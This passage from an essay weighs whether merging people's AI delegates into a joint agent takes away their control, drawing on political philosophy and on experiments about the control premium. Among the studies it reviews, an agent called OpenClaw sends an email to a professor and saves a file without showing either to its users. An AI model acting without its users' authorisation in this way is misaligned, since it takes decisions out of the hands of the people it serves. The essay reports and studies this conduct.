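The classic defence of this idea is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). Rousseau looks for a form of association in which each person unites with all the others, yet obeys only himself and remains as free as before. His solution sounds much like Dai's merger, because the members hand over everything they have to the community. He thinks they remain free because they share equally in making its laws, and freedom is obeying a law one has made for oneself.

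Rousseau's conditions, however, would rule out most mergers. He says citizens can't transfer their sovereignty to a representative. The English think they are free, he says, but they are free only while they elect their parliament, and slaves afterward. Ana and Ben would be in the same position if they agreed on a goal once and could never change it. He also requires laws to be general, which excludes a law about Ana's flat in August. And he distinguishes the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the "will of all", which is only a sum of private wills and looks a lot like a weighted sum of utilities.

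Some of Rousseau's ideas would not help Ana. He held that a citizen who loses a vote was mistaken about the general will, and that the community may force those who disobey the general will to be free. Few people would accept these claims as reasons to give up their flat to a neighbour.

A further difficulty, which Rousseau saw, is that each person's influence shrinks as the group grows. In a state of 10,000 citizens, each has one ten-thousandth of the sovereignty but has to obey all of the laws. One measure of influence is the chance of casting the deciding vote. If Ana votes with two other people, each equally likely to vote either way, she decides half the time, when the other two split. With 10,000 others, they split evenly only about 0.8% of the time. So merging everyone's delegates can't leave each principal with a substantial say, though merging two may.

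### When does a group decide?

List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them consistently. Consistency is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third flatmate, Carla, will buy a car if they can afford it and would use it enough.

| | Can we afford it? | Would we use it enough? | Should we buy it? |
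|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each flatmate is consistent, but a majority believes that each condition holds and a majority believes that they shouldn't buy the car. List and Pettit proved that when questions are connected in this way, no method, including majority voting, can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. To be a coherent agent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

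The flatmates can deal with this by voting on one question at a time, stopping when the answers clash, and discussing which answer to give up. Perhaps Ben persuades the others that they'd hardly drive in winter. A joint agent could instead resolve the clash with a formula, and its answers would be just as consistent. We can say that the group has a view in both cases, but the flatmates work it out themselves only when they discuss it.

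So "the group decided" can be true even when it would be misleading for its members to say "we decided". A pension fund can decide to sell its oil shares, and its members may learn about the sale from the newspaper.

Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention, set out in an article of 1993, comes closer to what we mean by "we". Two people share an intention to paint a house, roughly speaking, if

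- each intends that they paint it together;
- each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that fit together;
- all this is out in the open between them.

If one person plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it blue, their plans conflict, and they still have something to settle. It also doesn't count as painting the house together if one of them gets the other there by locking him in the boot of a car.

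Bratman's conditions can easily hold when Ana and Ben merge their delegates. Each intends that they merge, they have agreed on the weights, and both know this, so it is true that "we decided to merge". But when the joint agent gives Ben's cousin the keys, Ana may not know there was a question, let alone have a plan that fits with Ben's. At most, she and Ben decided to let the joint agent decide. A couple who let a travel agent pick a surprise destination wouldn't say "we decided to go to Lisbon", though they would if the agent had suggested Lisbon and they had both agreed.

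This isn't conclusive, because Bratman offers his conditions as enough for a shared intention, and there may be other ways of having one. His conditions also suit two people painting together much better than a million principals, who can't keep track of each other's plans. For large groups, we need conditions that are less demanding but still require more than being affected.

### Is a weight enough?

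A weight in the joint agent's utility function ensures that Ana's preferences make a difference, but it doesn't seem to make her a participant in the decision, as a vote would. A family deciding whether to move to the countryside might give the dog's happiness the same weight as everyone else's. The dog's love of fields may well change the outcome, but nobody would say that the dog helped to decide.

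Unlike the dog, Ana could take part in the decision. To do so, she must be able to know that the question is open and to say something that could change the answer. Her words must also count as a contribution to the decision, not just as evidence about her preferences. If Ana tells Ben that his cousin smokes and the flat has just been painted, she gives him a reason, which he may accept or dispute. If a joint agent reads the same facts in her messages and adjusts her utility by 0.5, it has gained information, but Ana hasn't taken part in the decision.

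Ordinary votes can fall short in a similar way. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen argues that democracy is better understood as government by discussion than as elections alone. Dictators have won huge electoral victories even when votes were counted and no one was coerced at the ballot box, because censorship and fear had already kept people from hearing or making the case against the ruler.

Ana can take part in a decision without getting her way. A committee member who argued against a plan and lost can truthfully say "we decided to do it, though I was against it". Taking part also requires more than having weight in the result. If we left someone out of every discussion and doubled her weight to compensate, she might get better results, but she would have no better claim to have decided anything.

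Most citizens of democracies take no part in making most laws, and it would be odd to hold a joint agent to a standard of participation that no parliament meets. A joint agent could consult people far more often than a parliament can. It could describe a proposal to each principal in her own terms, pass on objections and ask again. But every question takes up some of the time that people wanted to save by appointing delegates, so it would make sense to consult them only on general rules and the few decisions they care most about.

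Even full participation replaces individual control with shared control. If Ana and Ben can change the joint agent's goal whenever they agree, they govern themselves together, but Ana still can't keep her flat empty without Ben's consent. Whether people find a shared decision as satisfying as their own is partly an empirical question, and experiments with teams give some evidence on it.

### What a merger removes

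Delegating and merging differ in what Ana can do next. The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Does Ana's wish settle her own affairs? | Can she take decisions back alone? | Can she and Ben take them back together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own delegate, which she can dismiss | yes | yes | yes |
| Own delegate, which she can't dismiss | only if the delegate follows it | no | no |
| Joint agent with a fixed goal | only if Ben's wishes don't outweigh it | no | no |
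| Joint agent that both instruct by agreement | only if Ben agrees or the goal favours it | no | yes |

Ana lets her own delegate decide for her, but she can take those decisions back without asking anyone. In a merger she gives up that power, which is the loss that matters here. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because someone who does so uses his liberty once to give up all later use of it. A merger treats people nothing like slavery does, but by agreeing to an irrevocable one, Ana would also be using a free choice to give up later ones.

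Suppose Ana knows for certain that the joint agent will always give her what she would choose in her own affairs, and that nobody can alter the agent. Pettit's argument about masters no longer applies, and Sen would say that she has all the effective power she had before. She has lost only the ability to take over, which she would never use. A person who never wants to leave her country loses something comparable when the government closes the border. Most of us would feel that loss, but much of the feeling comes from suspicion about why the border closed, and Ana has no grounds for such suspicion. If the ability to take over still has some value, Ana may reasonably care about losing it, but it is hard to believe that everyone must.

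In several situations, the merger removes nothing at all, at least in the way of control:

- She couldn't instruct or dismiss her delegate in the first place.
- She can no longer make or revoke decisions herself, as in the case of the unconscious patient, and nobody else holds that power on her behalf.
- The merger covers only matters that she could never settle alone, such as the price Ben will pay for her bicycle, and leaves her free to keep the bicycle.
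- She can withdraw at any time, with everything she put in.

The last of these is hardly a merger in Dai's sense, because an agent that either party can dissolve at will is more like a shared employee. It also gives Ben no more assurance than a promise from Ana would.

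## Do people give up money to keep a decision?

Ana may care about being able to overrule her delegate even if she would never do it. One way to test whether people care about this, and how much, is to let them pay to keep a decision. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision, and the control premium is the expected gain a person gives up to keep that right.

Some investors seem to pay a control premium, since they manage their own savings and earn less than an index fund would have given them. But they may be acting on beliefs about results, such as that they can beat the market or that fund managers can't be trusted. To isolate a wish to decide, an experimenter has to know how much each person thought she was giving up.

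### Pricing the same gamble twice

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to do this. One participant, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and may pass it to another participant, the agent. Whoever has the right chooses between two versions of the project. In most rounds, one version pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. The person with the right also chooses an effort level of up to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and pays for that effort. The experiment has four steps:

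1. The principal chooses the version and the effort she wants if she keeps the right. The agent does the same for himself, and neither sees the other's choices.
2. The principal states the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the right. If his chosen effort is at least that high, he gets the right. Otherwise she keeps it.
3. Her answers determine two lotteries. The control lottery is the gamble she faces if she keeps the right. The delegation lottery is the gamble she faces if the agent chooses his favourite version and makes exactly the minimum effort.
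4. Later, she sees both lotteries again, with no mention of agents or control. For each one, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead.

In one round, for example, a successful project pays the principal 220 points in her version and 190 in the agent's, and a failed project pays her 100. If she keeps the right to decide and chooses an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, for an average of 136. If she cares only about her average payoff, she should accept any agent whose effort is at least 40, because an effort of 40 gives her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136.

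Suppose she insists on an effort of 60. The delegation lottery then gives her a 60% chance of 190 and a 40% chance of 100, or 154 on average. She has treated 136 with control as equal to 154 without it, so control seems to be worth 18 points to her. In general,

value of the control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = value of the delegation lottery.

The principal's guess about how hard the agent will work doesn't affect this measure. Her minimum works like the highest price you would authorise a friend to pay for you at an auction. If she sets it too high, she may miss an agent she would rather have had, and if too low, she may get one she didn't want. Her best answer is therefore the effort at which she is indifferent, whatever effort she expects from the agent.

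The principal's attitude to risk does not affect the result, because she applies the same attitude when she sets the minimum and when she prices the lotteries. If control were worth nothing to her, she should give the same price to two lotteries that she earlier found equally good. The lotteries also pay another participant what the agent would have received, so any concern she has for the agent's earnings does not affect the result either.

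She might still hope that the agent will generously choose her favourite version. If so, the delegation lottery is worse than the delegation she had in mind, so the method understates her control premium.

### The size of the premium

In an earlier version of the study, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) reported that principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries on average. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) give the same figure for the 2014 article. They repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and found a premium of 17.0%.

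Most of the original participants paid a premium, and the average premium was positive in all ten versions of the game. People who paid a high premium in one version tended to do so in others, which suggests a fairly stable preference. The premium was larger when more money was at stake, so people weren't just paying a small fixed amount for the fun of running a project.

If the 4 and 6 in the example of Ana and Ben were thousands of euros, a premium of 16.7% would lead Ana to refuse any merger that gave her less than about €4,670. She would turn down a joint agent that matched her delegate's €4,000 but accept one that brought her €6,000. We should be careful applying the percentage to decisions this large, though. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used the same method with students in France and Japan. In France, with a human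 agent, the premium averaged 29.8 points when stakes were low and 52.8 when they were about twice as high. But 100 points were worth €2.50, so the larger premium was only about €1.32.

### Would a loyal agent make a difference?

Bartling and colleagues found that the premium on keeping a decision rose as the agent's interests came closer to the principal's. We would expect the opposite if people held on to decisions mainly because the agent had different aims. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern in France after taking account of the stakes, but in Japan it was clear only when a computer program could take over the decision.

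The main selling point of AI delegates is loyalty. But if people give up the most money to keep a decision when the agent wants the same outcome they do, then making a delegate or a joint agent more loyal won't remove their wish to decide. That wish may even become their only reason to refuse.

But another possible explanation is that the principal doesn't care about control and just asks the agent for as much effort as she would make herself. This may seem fair to her, but she forgets that she saves the cost of effort when he does the work. The table gives the results for the five low-stakes games, assuming that she ignores risk and chooses the effort that is best for her.

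| Principal's payoff from success: her version, agent's version | Effort | Average if she keeps the right | Average if the agent makes the same effort | Apparent premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180, 140 | 40 | 116 | 116 | 0 |
| 220, 160 | 60 | 136 | 136 | 0 |
| 220, 190 | 60 | 136 | 154 | 18 |
| 280, 235 | 90 | 181 | 221.5 | 40.5 |
| 260, 260 | 80 | 164 | 228 | 64 |

The other five games double all these amounts. So this rule of thumb would produce an apparent premium of about 15% on average, close to the measured 16.7%. The premium would also rise with the stakes and be largest when the principal and agent agree on the project, as in the experiments.

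The rule can't fully explain the premium. It implies none in the four games with the sharpest conflict of interest, yet French principals facing a human agent paid one in all ten, as did the individuals in Cologne. Principals in France and Japan asked the agent for exactly their own chance of success in only about a fifth of cases, but many may have followed the rule roughly, since on average they asked for 59.8% and planned 63.6% for themselves. Ferreira and colleagues argue against confusion as an explanation, because participants answered practice questions first and those who did better on a reasoning test paid about the same premium as the others.

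There is therefore good evidence that principals pay something for control, but the finding about loyal agents is less certain. Even in the games without a conflict over the project, the agent paid for his own effort. This gave him a reason to do less, so he wasn't loyal in the way an AI delegate could be.

### What are people paying for?

A person might keep a decision because she doesn't want anyone else to control what happens to her, because she enjoys power over others, or because she wants to carry out her own plan. Ferreira and colleagues call these motives independence, power and self-reliance. They separated the motives by varying who would receive the right to decide if the principal gave it up, and whose money was at stake.

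Some principals faced a human agent, as in the original experiment. Others faced a bot with no human behind it, so nobody could control them and they had no power over anyone. In a third version, a bot decided on behalf of a human who only received the payoffs. Principals then had power over another person's earnings, but no person could decide theirs. The average premiums, in points, were:

| Who gets the right if the principal gives it up | Possible motives | France | Japan |
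|---|---|---|---|
| A human agent | independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A bot acting for a passive human | power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A bot alone | self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

The first row minus the second gives the value of independence, and the second minus the third gives the value of power. In France, independence was worth −1.1 points and power 5.9, and neither differed significantly from zero. In Japan, both were negative, at −12.1 and −9.5, but the evidence for this was weak. Only self-reliance was positive and statistically significant, and it was about equally strong in both countries.

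The bots chose their effort at random, so principals may simply have disliked leaving things to chance. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues ran further sessions with bots that had a 95% chance of choosing an effort level announced in advance. The premium didn't fall significantly.

If people want to carry out their own plans, they have as much reason to keep decisions from an AI agent as from a person. Pettit's worry about having a master would explain little of why they pay to keep a decision. But "self-reliance" here means whatever part of that value remains when no other person is involved. It includes any mistakes in setting the minimum effort, since someone who asks too much of a human agent can do the same with a bot.

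A simpler experiment avoids this problem. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, first gave people a series of choices between two lotteries, changing one prize until each person liked both equally. The researchers then measured how much participants would pay to choose between those two lotteries themselves instead of letting a stranger choose. Participants did not have to exert effort or set a minimum, and because they liked both lotteries equally, they had no reason to care which one the stranger picked.

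Among 1,422 people online, the average premium was 5.2% of the expected utility at stake. It was 5.3% among the half who had chosen most consistently, whose indifference was therefore easiest to establish. This is probably the best evidence that some people value choosing apart from its results. It also suggests that the choice itself is worth much less to them than 16.7%, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

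People differ widely around this average. While 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. So we can't assume that everyone loses something when a joint agent takes over. More than a quarter of these people might see it as a benefit.

When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average premium fell by half, although 46.7% of participants would still pay to choose. This is hard to reconcile with the French and Japanese results. Replacing a person with a bot made no significant difference to how much people valued independence in France, and it may have raised the premium in Japan. An earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel also found that people care about independence, but not about power or freedom of choice. Whether people mainly want to act for themselves or to keep others from deciding for them seems to depend on the task. Experiments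 with actual AI agents are a better guide to how people will treat them, because an AI agent differs from both a stranger and a coin.

### Keeping a decision together

If Ana and Ben can instruct a joint agent by agreement, each shares control with the other. Buffat and colleagues tested whether pairs care as much about keeping a decision as individuals do. They had 30 teams of two play the principal. The partners could chat for as long as they liked but had to agree on every answer. The teams paid an average premium of 17.6%, almost the same as individuals.

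After the experiment, the researchers asked each person whether she had felt excluded from the team's decisions and whether she had at some point given up. In 21 teams, both partners answered no to both questions. These smooth teams paid a premium of 8.6%, and in four of the ten games the premium didn't differ significantly from zero. In the other nine teams, at least one partner answered yes to at least one question. These conflict teams paid a premium of 38.7%. Before chatting with their partner, 33.3% of people in conflict teams had settled on a proposal about the minimum effort, compared with 9.5% in smooth teams.

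These results don't establish that deciding well together makes people stop caring about control, because there were only nine teams and the researchers didn't choose which ones quarreled. People who care a great deal about control may be harder to work with. Poor communication may also have led to careless answers, which can look like a premium for control.

The experiment also doesn't show whether people are as satisfied with shared control as with sole control. The teams chose between keeping a joint decision and giving it to an outsider, and no partner could pay to decide alone. The results tentatively suggest that Ana and Ben will hand a shared decision to a joint agent more readily if they get on well than if they quarrel. That would be unfortunate, since quarrelling partners have the most to gain from an agent that settles their disputes.

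Disputes over control may also stop companies from merging. Bartling and colleagues mention Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, two drug companies that in 1998 planned what would have been the largest merger ever. The plan failed because their top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what in the new company, a dispute that one contemporary account called a "clash of egos". The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired.

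The timing makes the story suggestive, but Bartling and colleagues offer it only as an anecdote. A top job brings pay, status and the chance to run a company in the way one thinks best, so the executives had plenty of instrumental reasons to hold out. Other things may have changed in two years. And most of the money lost by not merging belonged to the shareholders, whereas Ana would bear the loss herself if she turned down a better result.

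### Overconfidence, regret and ownership

People often keep a decision because they overestimate their own ability. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured this overestimation separately. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. In the setup described in their 2012 working paper, each participant first saw every question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that she, or her partner, would get it right. She then made ten choices between winning $20 if she answered one question correctly and winning $20 if her partner answered another correctly.

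For example, if she gives herself a 60% chance and her partner 70%, betting on herself costs her $2 on average by her own estimates. Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because any overconfidence is already included in the 60%. Attitudes to risk can't explain it either, since both bets pay either $20 or nothing.

Owens and colleagues found that participants bet on themselves rather than on a partner 64.9% of the time. Given what they believed, they would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximise their expected winnings. The average participant gave up 8 to 15% of expected earnings from the bets. In the working paper, whose figures differ somewhat, overconfidence explained about two thirds of the excess bets on oneself, and the control premium, the amount people give up to keep control, explained the rest. The most common premium was zero, and some people preferred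 to bet on their partner.

Owens and colleagues tested whether participants bet on themselves because they found it harder to judge a stranger's chances. They gave some participants more information, including the partner's own estimate and his score on an earlier quiz, but this barely reduced the premium. Still, participants were deciding whose performance would earn them money, which is a different kind of choice from picking a holiday. Some may have bet on themselves just because they found it more exciting to answer a question when $20 depended on it.

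Another kind of overconfidence is the illusion that one can influence chance. Ferreira and colleagues tested for it by asking participants what they would pay to stop a pair of electronic dice themselves, though the numbers changed too fast for anyone to choose the result. About two thirds of the principals in France and 72% in Japan would pay nothing, and those who would pay more to stop the dice did not have a significantly higher control premium.

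Regret is harder to exclude. If a principal hands over the project and it fails, she may blame herself for trusting the agent. She can't have that regret about a lottery that involves no agent, so her wish to avoid it would raise the measured premium. If Ana wants control only because she dreads blaming herself for a bad result, she has less to fear from a joint agent that never does worse than her delegate, though some people might call that dread part of the value of deciding. The wish to avoid regret can also lead people to give up a decision, since those who decide for themselves have nobody else to blame.

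The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one already has it. People often ask more for a mug they have just received than they would have paid for it. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, the principal started with the right to decide, so some of the 16.7% may come from her reluctance to give it up. The endowment effect can't explain all the evidence, because the participants in the quiz experiment didn't own either bet.

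If the endowment effect is large, though, Ana may demand a lot of money for her control over her delegate only because she already has it. Someone who grew up with a joint agent might pay very little to get that control. Both would have the same options, so it would be strange to say that only one of them lacks something valuable.

People might also be more cautious when pricing lotteries than when playing the delegation game, which would raise the measured premium. Ferreira and colleagues calculated that this could explain their results only if people were far more risk-averse than most participants in earlier experiments.

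### Is control worth what people pay for it?

Suppose that, after all these corrections, Ana would still pay to keep a decision. That would show that she wants to keep it. When economists call the value of a decision right "intrinsic", they mean only that someone wants the right apart from the payoffs it brings. But people also pay for horoscopes, so no measured price can establish that a decision right is worth having for its own sake.

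A person who gives up money to keep a decision may do so by mistake. A principal who forgets to count the cost of effort would presumably lower her minimum once somebody pointed this out, and she would lose nothing by doing so. The quiz experiment provides better evidence of a considered preference, because participants saw their own probability estimates on the screen when they placed their bets. Many still chose the bet they thought less likely to pay.

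Owens and colleagues note that people are plainly worse off when they lose money through a false belief, but it isn't clear that they are worse off when they give up money for control. If Ana knows what control costs and still wants it, she may be buying something she enjoys, much as someone might choose to walk when they could take the bus. On the view that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants on reflection, a merger that ignored this wish would make Ana worse off in that respect. On other views, we would still have to ask whether her wish is sensible. A man who would pay a great deal to keep every decision from his wife strongly prefers control, but his preference is not a good reason for him to have it.

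The price people put on a decision can also be lower than its value. Someone who sells her vote for €20 because she needs the money, or because she has never thought about what a vote is for, hasn't shown that it is worth only that much. Similarly, the people who would pay to let a stranger choose between two equally good lotteries haven't shown that they would be better off if a stranger chose their careers.

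The experiments are an especially limited guide to mergers because each decision was small and separate. A person who hands one project to a stranger is still in charge of the rest of her life. If she gave up all her decisions permanently, she might want much more than 16.7% in return. Or she might want less, because a euro is little to pay for the satisfaction of doing something oneself, but a sixth of one's income is a lot.

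## How willing are people to hand decisions to AI agents?

In the experiments on the control premium, people mostly kept decisions for themselves rather than hand them to a stranger, a coin or a simple bot. AI agents are a harder test of the wish to decide for oneself, because an agent may be better at the task than the person it acts for, and keeping the decision can then lead to a worse result.

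### Adviser, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game online in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips in each of four colours. Most colours were worth different amounts to different players, so everyone could gain by trading, but nobody knew the others' values. On her turn, a player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two would accept or decline. A game lasted nine turns, and players who gained more received a larger bonus.

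Everyone played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each:

- an adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore;
- a coach commented on a move that the player had drafted;
- a delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or veto it.

One AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three kinds of help. Players could also decline help on any turn, so someone who had used the delegate could take over again on her next turn, much as Ana can dismiss her own delegate. After the games, players said which kind of help they would want if they played again.

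| Kind of help | Would choose it next time | Offers made with its help | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | 54.9% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15.2% | 43.4% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 48.5% | +0.084 |
| None | 21.4% | – | – |

The last column gives gains as a share of the most a group could have gained. The baseline is 0.537, achieved by groups that played without AI in an earlier experiment. Only access to the delegate seems to have helped, and the evidence is weak, since its p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons.

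Zhu and colleagues infer that many people would rather stay in control than get the best results. But people stated this preference more strongly than they acted on it. Players let the delegate make almost half of their offers, not much less than the share they made with the adviser. When they asked the adviser for an offer, they sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time, so even if they valued being able to revise its suggestions, they usually didn't do so.

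### Why players wanted to stay in control

One player who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Another, who wanted no AI, distrusted it and expected to make better decisions alone. People who chose the delegate mostly wanted less work, and one wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." This fits the earlier finding that more than a quarter of people would pay to let a stranger choose for them.

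Zhu and colleagues emphasise control when they discuss these answers, but people who preferred the adviser most often said they did so because it was effective. Control was the main concern only among those who wanted no AI, and the researchers grouped it with distrust. Someone who distrusts the AI may want to decide because she thinks it will get the decision wrong, which is a concern about results.

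Players were also deliberately not told that the AI bargained better than people. So a player who cared only about her bonus could sensibly prefer the adviser, because she could use its good suggestions and discard the bad ones.

Another problem is that the AI took 10.55 seconds on average to respond, and a turn lasted only 60 seconds. Players with the adviser or coach had to read the response and act on it in the time left, while the delegate made the move for them. Some may have made hurried offers of their own instead, so time pressure could explain part of the delegate's advantage. The delay doesn't explain why people preferred the adviser, because it made the adviser less convenient.

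It isn't clear that anyone gave up gains by keeping control. In games with the delegate, players who never let it make an offer gained slightly more on average (0.218) than those who did (0.201). Zhu and colleagues suggest that better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves. Players may also benefit when others use a delegate, because the delegate makes them better offers. In that case, a player who refuses to use one makes the group worse off but may lose nothing herself.

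### Flights, recipes and emotional support

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about everyday life, where people have more reason to care about choosing for its own sake than they do in a game with coloured chips. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas, and each person answered questions about one scenario from each area. The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

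The answers varied with the task, averaging 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Across all areas, people wanted the AI to do everything in 15.0% of cases and nothing in 16.0%.

Respondents also rated how worried they were that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task. Those who worried more wanted less automation, even after Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust, expected savings and other factors. But the link is weak. Going from no worry to extreme worry is associated with wanting about 0.3 points less automation, while going from no trust in the AI to complete trust is associated with wanting about 1.9 points more.

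Fulfilment can also come from doing something rather than from deciding about it. A keen cook may not mind who picks the recipe, and a traveller may want to choose her destination but not to book the flight. Wheeler and colleagues didn't separate doing from deciding, so their finding may reflect a wish to keep doing an activity rather than to keep making the decisions about it.

They argue that people want to keep final authority while the AI does much of the work. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly mentioned keeping approval, review or the final say. This probably underestimates how many people want it, because respondents were asked only how the AI should do the task, and some may have taken their own final say for granted. People who wanted no automation didn't get the question.

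All the scenarios were hypothetical, and respondents may feel differently about an agent that has actually spent their money. Most of them also already knew a fair amount about AI.

### An email sent without asking

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on a user's own computer and can send emails, edit files and run commands. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used it for five tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first.

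All 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 out of 5, while the averages for the other tasks ranged from 2.40 to 2.85. The lowest was for checking an assignment before submission, although the researchers had given that task the highest stakes. In that task the agent only reported what it found, and the student could still decide what to do. Most students thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call their reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent did something its user hadn't authorised, even if it did it well.

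Quality may still have been part of the problem, because students rated the email as the least successful task, at 3.70 out of 5. The agent also may not have exceeded its authority, since the task was to draft *and send* an email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the message but still wanted to check it first, in case there was something to add or leave out. That concern is about results, since a perfect delegate would have known what to include.

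In another task, the students asked OpenClaw for a two-day schedule, and it also saved a file without telling them. Eight of the 20 said this surprised them, although the schedule was useful. They may simply have wanted to know what the agent was doing, and a joint agent could tell them that without letting them decide anything.

People who choose to use OpenClaw complain mostly about its dependability and running costs. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by the value at stake and whether the user's experience had met it. These two concerns accounted for 55.3% of the posts in which the experience fell short.

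Many users kept giving the agent more access. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Another complained that it never carried out its plan, however often he approved it. Fewer posts were about limits on the agent's access than about dependability, but the people who wrote about limits were no more satisfied. Their experience matched what they valued in 44.4% of cases, compared with 46.9% for dependability.

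The students were new to such agents, and the email went to someone whose opinion mattered to them. The Reddit users had already decided to install an agent, so they probably mind giving up decisions less than most people do. Ma and colleagues also counted posts rather than people, so frequent posters have more influence on the figures. The two studies suggest that people object most to unauthorised actions when other people will see them and nobody can undo them, but that in daily use people complain more often about unreliable agents.

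### Would it help to know that the AI is better?

Telling people about the AI's advantage doesn't seem to remove their reluctance. In two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, participants delegated too rarely even when they knew the agent outperformed them. They were reluctant to delegate to either human or AI agents, but somewhat less so with the AI. Distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation. A person who knows an agent does better on average may still decide for herself because she believes she will do better this time.

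Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, come closer to putting a price on control. They varied how much participants were paid for ceding control to an algorithm, and told only some of them how well it performed. At some payment amounts, this information made participants more willing to rely on the algorithm. Without it, part of the payment people require to give up control may be compensation for relying on an algorithm whose performance they don't know.

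*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants run firms and set prices. In one version, they can get recommendations from an algorithm for a series of rounds and override any of them. In the other, they can have the algorithm set every price until the series ends. This is close to the difference between a delegate that Ana can overrule and one that she can't. But the algorithm is free in both versions, so participants' choices show only whether they will use it, not how much they would pay to keep the override. The two versions may also lead to different profits, for example because people override good recommendations.

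The sessions that Ferreira and colleagues ran with predictable bots may be the closest anyone has come to holding the results constant. But those bots only picked a number and a project, and didn't have to work out what their principals wanted.

### Nobody was offered a merger

In all these studies, people hand decisions to an agent that acts for them alone. The studies give some idea of which decisions people would want to keep out of a merger and when they would want to approve an action first. They provide no evidence on whether people mind an agent that also serves somebody else, or how much more they would want in return for a decision they could never take back.

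The bargaining game suggests how much a merger might be worth. In a simulation where three copies of the AI each traded for a different player, the group achieved 59.5% of the possible gains. A joint agent that knew how much each player valued every chip could in principle give each chip to whoever valued it most and achieve the full amount, about two thirds more. One of the players might get less than before unless the agent compensated her. Zhu and colleagues didn't offer their players this option, so we don't know how many of those who preferred the adviser would have accepted it.

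### A direct test

An experiment could measure how much people would pay to keep their AI delegates from being merged. It could extend the method of Freundt and colleagues, who gave people a choice between two lotteries they liked equally.

1. Before anyone mentions AI, each of them compares pairs of packages, such as a restaurant meal and a concert ticket, and adjusts the cash in one package until both seem equally good. Each person will receive one package from every pair.
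2. Ana and Ben learn that some combinations cost less, such as two tickets to the same concert. A joint agent would look for these savings on behalf of both. For now, the experimenter pays them the same amount in savings whoever chooses the packages, so no arrangement pays better than another.
3. They try out the AI and see its record, so they don't have to guess how well it works.
4. Ana states the smallest extra payment she would accept to let an AI choose her packages, under each of the arrangements below. The amount can be negative if she would rather not choose.
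5. The experimenter picks one arrangement and one payment at random. If the payment is at least as high as Ana's minimum for that arrangement, she gets both. Otherwise she chooses for herself. As with the minimum effort in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, she has no reason to exaggerate.

Her answers might look like this:

| Who chooses Ana's packages | Can she reverse the choice? | Smallest payment she would accept |
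|---|---|---|
| Her own delegate | yes | €1 |
| Her own delegate | no | €3 |
| A joint agent that also chooses for Ben | no | €4 |

In this example, delegating costs Ana €1, losing the power to reverse the choice costs another €2, and sharing the agent with Ben costs €1 more. A person who cares only about results would answer zero each time. If most people gave the same answer in the last two rows, they would dislike mergers because they can't take decisions back, and not because the agent also serves somebody else.

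Some people might pay to choose because they expect to do better, even when choosing can't improve the result. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) offered participants the right to make a decision they had no information about. Those who believed that choosing would improve their chances paid more for it. The experimenter should therefore ask Ana what she expects from each arrangement, and analyse her answers separately if she expects better packages when she picks them herself.

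Ana may also dislike being affected by another person more than she dislikes sharing an agent. To separate these two motives, some participants could share the joint agent with a bot instead of Ben. To check for the endowment effect, half the participants could start with a joint agent and say how much they would pay to leave it.

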